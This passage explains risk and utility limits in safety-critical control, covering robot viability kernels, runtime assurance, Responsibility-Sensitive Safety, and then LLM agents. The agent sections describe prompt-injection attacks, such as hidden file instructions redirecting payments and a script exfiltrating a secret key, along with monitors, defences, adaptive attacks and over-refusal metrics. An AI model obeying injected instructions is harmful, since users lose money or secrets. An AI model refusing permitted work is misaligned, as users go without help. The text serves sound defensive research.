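$$\{x : \text{from } x, \text{ some policy keeps } R(t) \le R_{\max} \text{ and } U(t) \ge U_{\min} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

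For example, a delivery robot might have a battery that holds 5 units. An hour of deliveries uses one unit, and an hour at the dock adds one. The robot must never run flat in a corridor (safety) or go two hours in a row without delivering (usefulness).

Suppose the robot has one unit of battery charge left and has just spent an hour waiting for an occupied dock. Both limits still hold, but if it delivers, its battery runs out, and if it charges, it breaks the usefulness requirement, so this state is outside the kernel. If the robot has one unit left after an hour of deliveries instead, it can charge for an hour, deliver for an hour, and repeat this forever, so that state is inside the kernel.

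For a model with finitely many states, a program can compute the kernel. It starts with all the states that meet both limits now and removes any state where every action leads out of the set. This may leave other states with no action that stays in the set, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. An action with an uncertain outcome counts as staying in the set only if all its possible outcomes do.

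Suppose a fault halves the charging rate. Each two-hour cycle now uses one unit and restores half of one, so the battery runs down whatever the robot does. The elimination removes every state, leaving the kernel empty. Yet a robot with a full battery that has just had an hour off can meet both limits for another 16 hours. A monitor that compares only current risk and utility with their limits would report no problem during that time, when the hospital could be repairing the dock or reassigning the deliveries.

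The kernel therefore shows whether a system damaged by a disruption can still stay within its risk limit and provide the minimum service from its current state. It is hard to compute for realistic machines, since ten variables with 100 possible values each give $10^{20}$ states. A barrier function avoids this computation by certifying a smaller set that engineers can describe with a formula. That set lies inside the kernel for the risk limit alone, so states in it may still lead to a loss of service.

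### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers can rarely prove much about a complex controller such as a large neural network. With *runtime assurance*, they let it run but have a monitor check its commands and switch to a simple, trusted controller when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic version, the Simplex architecture, and gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its trusted controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings and pulling up.

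The switching rule fits on two lines. In the form given by *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), it is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S,\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$S$ must contain only states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. For an aircraft, this excludes some states above the ground. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, needs one second to roll, and can then curve upwards with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. It loses 141 metres during the roll and 293 during the pull-up, so the monitor must switch to the backup at a height of at least 434 metres. At 500 metres the aircraft is still recoverable, but one more second of the dive would take it down to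 359 metres, which is too low for the backup to prevent a crash.

The backup must also work after the disruption that makes it necessary, and it must leave the robot in a safe state. A robot in the path of a stretcher therefore cannot simply stop.

The system can instead compute a fallback during operation. It keeps the most recent trajectory it has shown to be safe and follows it if it can't find a new one. This suits settings where no single manoeuvre always works. However, the stored trajectory may be unsafe if the predictions behind it were wrong, for example if a hospital porter has since left a bed in the robot's path.

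Safety filters have a similar weakness. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists three premises behind their guarantee. The barrier function must be valid for the commands the robot can carry out, the optimisation must have a solution throughout the trip, and the certified set must contain no failure states. If no permitted command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter returns no command. The filters in that work avoid this by allowing heavily penalised violations of the condition. The robot then always has a command, but it may no longer be provably safe.

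A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor that compares successive sensor readings with their model and starts a fail-safe action, such as stopping, if the readings don't fit the model. Even if the monitor reacts promptly, the robot may not be able to avoid a collision. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has kept 1.70 metres from a stretcher, on the assumption that nothing moves faster than 1 metre per second, but the stretcher approaches at 3 metres per second. A safe distance would have been 3.90 metres. Even if the robot brakes at once, it is still moving at about half a metre per second when they collide.

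Most of these designs protect only against harm. A monitor that stops the system whenever safety is uncertain is easy to trust, but it may leave the system useless for much of the day. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a test of usefulness. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command still leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A command that makes the mission impossible fails this check even if it avoids every collision and so, like a state outside the kernel, looks harmless.

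### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars in traffic can't keep enough distance to avoid every crash that other drivers might cause. A car surrounded in the middle lane, for example, has no escape if another car swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposed a narrower goal, that a self-driving car should never cause a crash. The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). If every car followed the model's rules, no crashes would happen.

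The best-known rule sets a minimum distance to the car ahead:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$. For its reaction time $\rho$, the rear car may still be accelerating at $a$, and it then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

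Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car reacts in half a second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 40.4 metres. If the gap falls below this, for example because another car cuts in, the rear car must brake. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also required the rules to be useful. A car that follows them should be able to drive with some agility, because an overcautious car confuses other drivers and holds up traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving.

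One criticism is that the minimum distance depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance would fall from 40.4 to 12.8 metres. On a wet road that halved both cars' braking, it would rise to 70.5 metres. The usual reply is that stating the assumptions openly lets regulators argue about them, whereas a neural network's following distance has no stated justification. IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, takes this approach. It lists the kinds of assumptions such models should cover but leaves open the hardest decision, which is what values to use. Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² would shorten the gap to 32 metres and make cut-ins less likely, but the gap might be too short if the front car braked harder than that.

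The formula also assumes that speeds and distances are known. If the car's sensors underestimate its own speed by 1 metre per second and overestimate the speed of the car ahead by the same amount, it needs a gap of 48.7 metres, not 40.4. Designers can add a margin for these errors, as Mitsch and colleagues do for their robots, but this lengthens the gap and doesn't help if the sensors miss a car altogether.

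Another complaint, made in *Algorithmic Ethics*, is that the original proposal expresses its rules in equations of motion and not in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences systematically. The paper offers a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses part of the complaint differently. It formalises the model in KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover used for the ground robots, and proves that cars travelling in the same lane don't collide. It also proves that the model is optimal in the direction of travel, which fits the formula, since any shorter gap would lead to a crash in the assumed worst case.

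Critics also object to making blame the test of safety, because a car could be in many crashes without causing any of them under the rules, and the people in it could still be hurt. To address this, RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. But the proof covers only crashes that a car causes, and it does not estimate how many people will be hurt on roads where human drivers break the rules.

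The model's requirement for usefulness is weaker than its requirement for safety. Usefulness guided the choice of rules, but the model sets no minimum usefulness for a car and includes no proof that the car can reach its destination, like the proofs that a ground robot can reach its waypoint. For example, a robotaxi could wait at a dark junction for an hour without breaking any of the distance rules.

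## Software agents that refuse, halt or come under attack

Software agents, like robots and robotaxis, must stay within safety boundaries while maintaining a minimum level of usefulness. In these agents, a large language model chooses each step and carries it out through tools such as an email account, a payment system or a command line. An agent's utility is the share of tasks it completes, and its risk comes from harmful actions it takes while working on them.

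Disruptions include tools that fail and instructions from people the agent doesn't work for. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same stream of words and can't reliably tell instructions from data.

### Three scores for one agent

The usual way to score such agents comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates office, messaging, travel and banking accounts. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. An attacker's goal might be to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account. After each run, Debenedetti and colleagues check the state of the accounts with ordinary code rather than a language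 model, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

*Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The *attack success rate* is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted. The last row of this table follows from the definitions, and the others are measurements of 2024 models:

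| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| An agent that refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent that refuses everything has the best attack score but is useless. Command-R+ shows a milder form of the same problem, since a model that fails at most tasks will also fail at most of the attacker's. One real defence, a program that screened tool results for injections, came very close to the result of refusing everything. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, it kept attack success to 0.9%, but the agent completed none of the benign tasks, according to figures reproduced in *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026).

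*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that utility under attack needs its own score because a defence can block an attack either while the agent keeps working or by leaving it unable to work. In *INFUSE* (2026), for example, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but its utility fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A defence can also raise utility under attack, because an agent that the attacker fails to divert is more likely to finish the user's task. *APEX* (2026) reports this effect on five of six benchmarks. Of 86 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 66 give attack success or a similar measure as their main result, and only 19 of those also give utility under the same attack.

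The attack success rate leaves out how often attacks occur and how much harm they do, so it doesn't measure risk on its own. If an agent faces one attack a day and 1% succeed, its owner should expect three or four successful attacks a year. The rate also counts a phishing link sent to a colleague the same as an emptied bank account.

### CaMeL: keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which a team including Debenedetti published in 2025, protects agents through the way it divides up the work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which would handle the banking task roughly as follows:

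1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the account number and amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and a policy checks those labels before each tool call.

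An instruction in the file to empty the account can't add a second payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads the file. The attacker might still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. The label shows that the number came from the file, so a policy can block the payment. But the account number on a genuine bill also comes from the file, so this policy would block the payment the user wanted too.

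Planning in advance also reduces utility. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes but can't add a branch. This helps when the planner has foreseen the possibilities. In the open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn*, however, the agent often learns what to do next only from what it finds. Defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their utility on these tasks.

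*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) predicted that this kind of separation would reduce an email assistant's utility only slightly in most uses. Hempel and colleagues measured a much larger loss when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent. With CaMeL, the agent completed 38.0% of benign tasks, compared with 82.7% without it, and attack success fell from 47.0% to 0.2%, or about one case in 629.

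Hempel and colleagues were testing a design that competes with CaMeL, and they ran each configuration once. They also did not let a human approve blocked actions, so a user who could confirm the payment might recover some of the lost utility. The loss also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 completed only 29.8% of benign tasks undefended and 26.5% with CaMeL.

### Deciding later

The competing design, Kairos, tries to block fewer legitimate actions. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action must decide as soon as the agent proposes it, when an attack and legitimate work may look the same. Kairos can also hold the action while the agent carries on.

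Suppose an agent reads online instructions to install a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of a program. Many such scripts are harmless. Kairos lets the agent install it in a copy of the user's folder. When the script runs, it tries to send the user's secret key to a stranger, and a fixed policy blocks the request. Another language model then reviews the record and discards the script. If the script had been harmless, Kairos would have copied it to the real folder. But Kairos has to decide at once on requests whose answers the agent needs immediately, such as fetching a web page.

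| Defence (agent: GPT-4.1) | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 87.6% | 63.7% | 44.6% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls to suit the task | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| Kairos | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% |

When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every action it couldn't confirm was acceptable under its policy, benign utility fell by half, to 42.7%, and attack success barely changed. Holding actions can also make an agent less useful. On AgentDyn, Kairos's benign utility was close to the undefended agent's, at 51.7% against 53.3%. Under attack, however, it completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, partly because it was still holding actions that later steps depended on. Both benchmarks simulate their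 tools, so these scores don't measure how well Kairos interprets the file operations and network requests of a real computer.

#### Combining the scores

Hempel and colleagues rank defences by benign utility multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as it should. But repeating the user's request, which lets through 45% of attacks, scores 48.5 and ranks above CaMeL, which lets through 0.2% and scores 37.9.

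*Trust No Tool* (2026) proposes a score that also penalises mistakes directly:

$$J = \max\left(0,\; \frac{B + A}{2} - \rho M - N\right),$$

where $B$ is the share of malicious tool calls that the defence blocks, $M$ the share it accepts, $A$ the share of normal calls it accepts and $N$ the share it rejects. Rejecting everything gives $\tfrac12 - 1$, which the formula raises to zero. Accepting everything gives $\tfrac12 - \rho$, so it also scores zero if $\rho$, the penalty for accepting a malicious call, is at least one half. As with any penalty for harm, somebody still has to choose $\rho$.

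*FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents, measures security and utility separately, so a bank can set a limit on each. If a bank requires attack success of at most 5% and benign utility of at least 75%, Kairos is the only defence in the table that qualifies, and none qualifies if the limit on attack success is lowered to 1%.

### Attackers who try again

Newer models resist AgentDojo's original style of attack well. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found that fixed attacks succeeded on the first try in at most 2.2% of cases. Attacks that aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task succeeded more often, in 3.4% to 16.4% of cases on the first try and 7.5% to 32.4% within three tries.

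Attackers succeed more often when they can revise their text. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections worked on 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 web-browsing tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts per task, attackers succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against the other five models. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded in 41% of cases where the aim was to change the agent's answer, but in only 8% where the aim was to make it change something in an application. This distinction matters for risk because a wrong answer can mislead a user who trusts it, while a changed setting or a payment takes effect even if nobody reads the answer.

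Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can therefore overstate its value. *AutoDojo* (2026) added a filter to DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which already resisted over 90% of fixed attacks. The filter stopped the rest, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attackers who adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. In another test from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the defence Kairos let through 8.8% of adaptive attacks and lowered benign utility from 66.7% to 65.3%.

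### When a language model refuses

A language model can also have zero utility without being attacked, if it refuses its own user's request. Developers long trained models to judge each request and either answer in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this approach failing in OpenAI's o3 model. When a user asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full technical details. It refused outright when the user asked for the same details in a slightly more suspicious way, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

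OpenAI's alternative, "safe-completions", judges the answer instead. During training, each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

In an invented example, a full but dangerous answer scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal scores $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and general advice without the dangerous details scores $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so a model that has to decline can still get a higher reward than a bare refusal would.

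Multiplying the scores still lets the reward trade some safety for helpfulness, so it does not set a strict limit on harm. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the safe advice. The damage is limited because Yuan and colleagues give such intermediate scores only to borderline violations of low severity.

To test the method, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and graded both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think those failures were probably less severe. Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts:

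| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and a language model graded all of them except the human comparison. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more constructive.

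*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" from the company's perspective. One of its examples is a person who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Refusing to answer might hinder someone who wants to make a poison, but it could also result in someone mixing the chemicals by accident while cleaning.

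#### The case for refusing

The same document argues for refusing when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse. It lists seven things the model must never do, including giving serious help to people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Refusing always satisfies these rules because they only forbid actions. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong result, but they think predictability matters more when a mistake could be catastrophic.

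A rough calculation supports refusing some requests even when almost everyone who makes them is honest. Suppose one person in ten million who asks for a certain laboratory method would use it to kill a million people, and would fail without the model's help. Each answer then causes 0.1 deaths on average, far more than saving honest researchers a few hours could justify. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the model would cause one death per thousand answers. The result is different for a mistaken refund, because a shop can reverse it and learn from it.

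It is also harder to talk a model out of a fixed rule. If a model weighs costs and benefits case by case, an attacker can invent benefits. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want the model to become more suspicious when it meets a persuasive argument for breaking one of these rules.

This case covers only a narrow range of requests, and the burden falls on honest people such as vaccine researchers. Askell and Carlsmith reserve the fixed rules for flagrant cases and want the model to use judgement elsewhere. OpenAI also keeps outright refusal for users who state a clear intention to do harm.

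### Stopping halfway

Unlike an agent that refuses a task at the start, one that stops in the middle may leave things changed. Askell and Carlsmith compare the agent to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than abandon it partway through.

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each one from the old database as it goes. A monitor detects something suspicious and halts the agent after 6,000 records. The halt removes the risk from the agent's next action but creates another, because the records are now split between the two databases and any program that uses only one of them will fail to find thousands of customers.

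Database engineers solve this with *transactions*, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The database logs the changes and makes them permanent only when the agent commits the transaction. If the agent stops before then, the database undoes the changes (*rollback*), and all 10,000 records are back where they started. The agent can therefore stop safely at any point, but it loses the work it has done. *Checkpoints*, or saved states the agent can return to, reduce this loss. If the agent copies the records without deleting the originals and saves its progress every 1,000 records, it loses an average of 500 records of work when it halts.

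*Cordon* (2026), which adds transactions to tool-using agents, rolled back a failed run's file changes in a median of 4 milliseconds across 15 trials. Restoring the files is not always enough, because an agent that has forgotten its mistake may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and its surroundings, then adds information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent itself request a rollback and give a reason, then passes the lesson on to the next attempt.

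#### Actions that nobody can undo

Restoring a computer's files can't undo some of an agent's actions, such as booking a hotel. Engineers handle these with *compensation*, a further action that offsets the first. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

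*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. If each of five compensating actions works 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one cancelled trip in ten will have at least one action that is not undone. Software may also fail to recognise that compensation is necessary. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of tool calls and reverses them after an error, but if it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be wrong for a tool that sends emails.

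Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can create a new risk. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays Bob and then contacts a service he controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again. Banks normally detect repeated payments by their reference numbers, but the language model generates a new number for the second payment, so Bob gets the money twice. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. One remedy is to log outside actions separately from the checkpoint, so that a restored agent receives the recorded result instead of acting again. This works only if the software can identify which actions are irreversible.

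Kairos avoids some of these problems by sending requests only after it has approved them, so there is nothing to undo if it rejects one. Designers can also put irreversible steps last, after any others that might fail. This isn't possible in tasks where later steps depend on the reply to an irreversible one. For those tasks, the operator should decide beforehand when the agent may stop immediately and when it should first complete or cancel what it has started.
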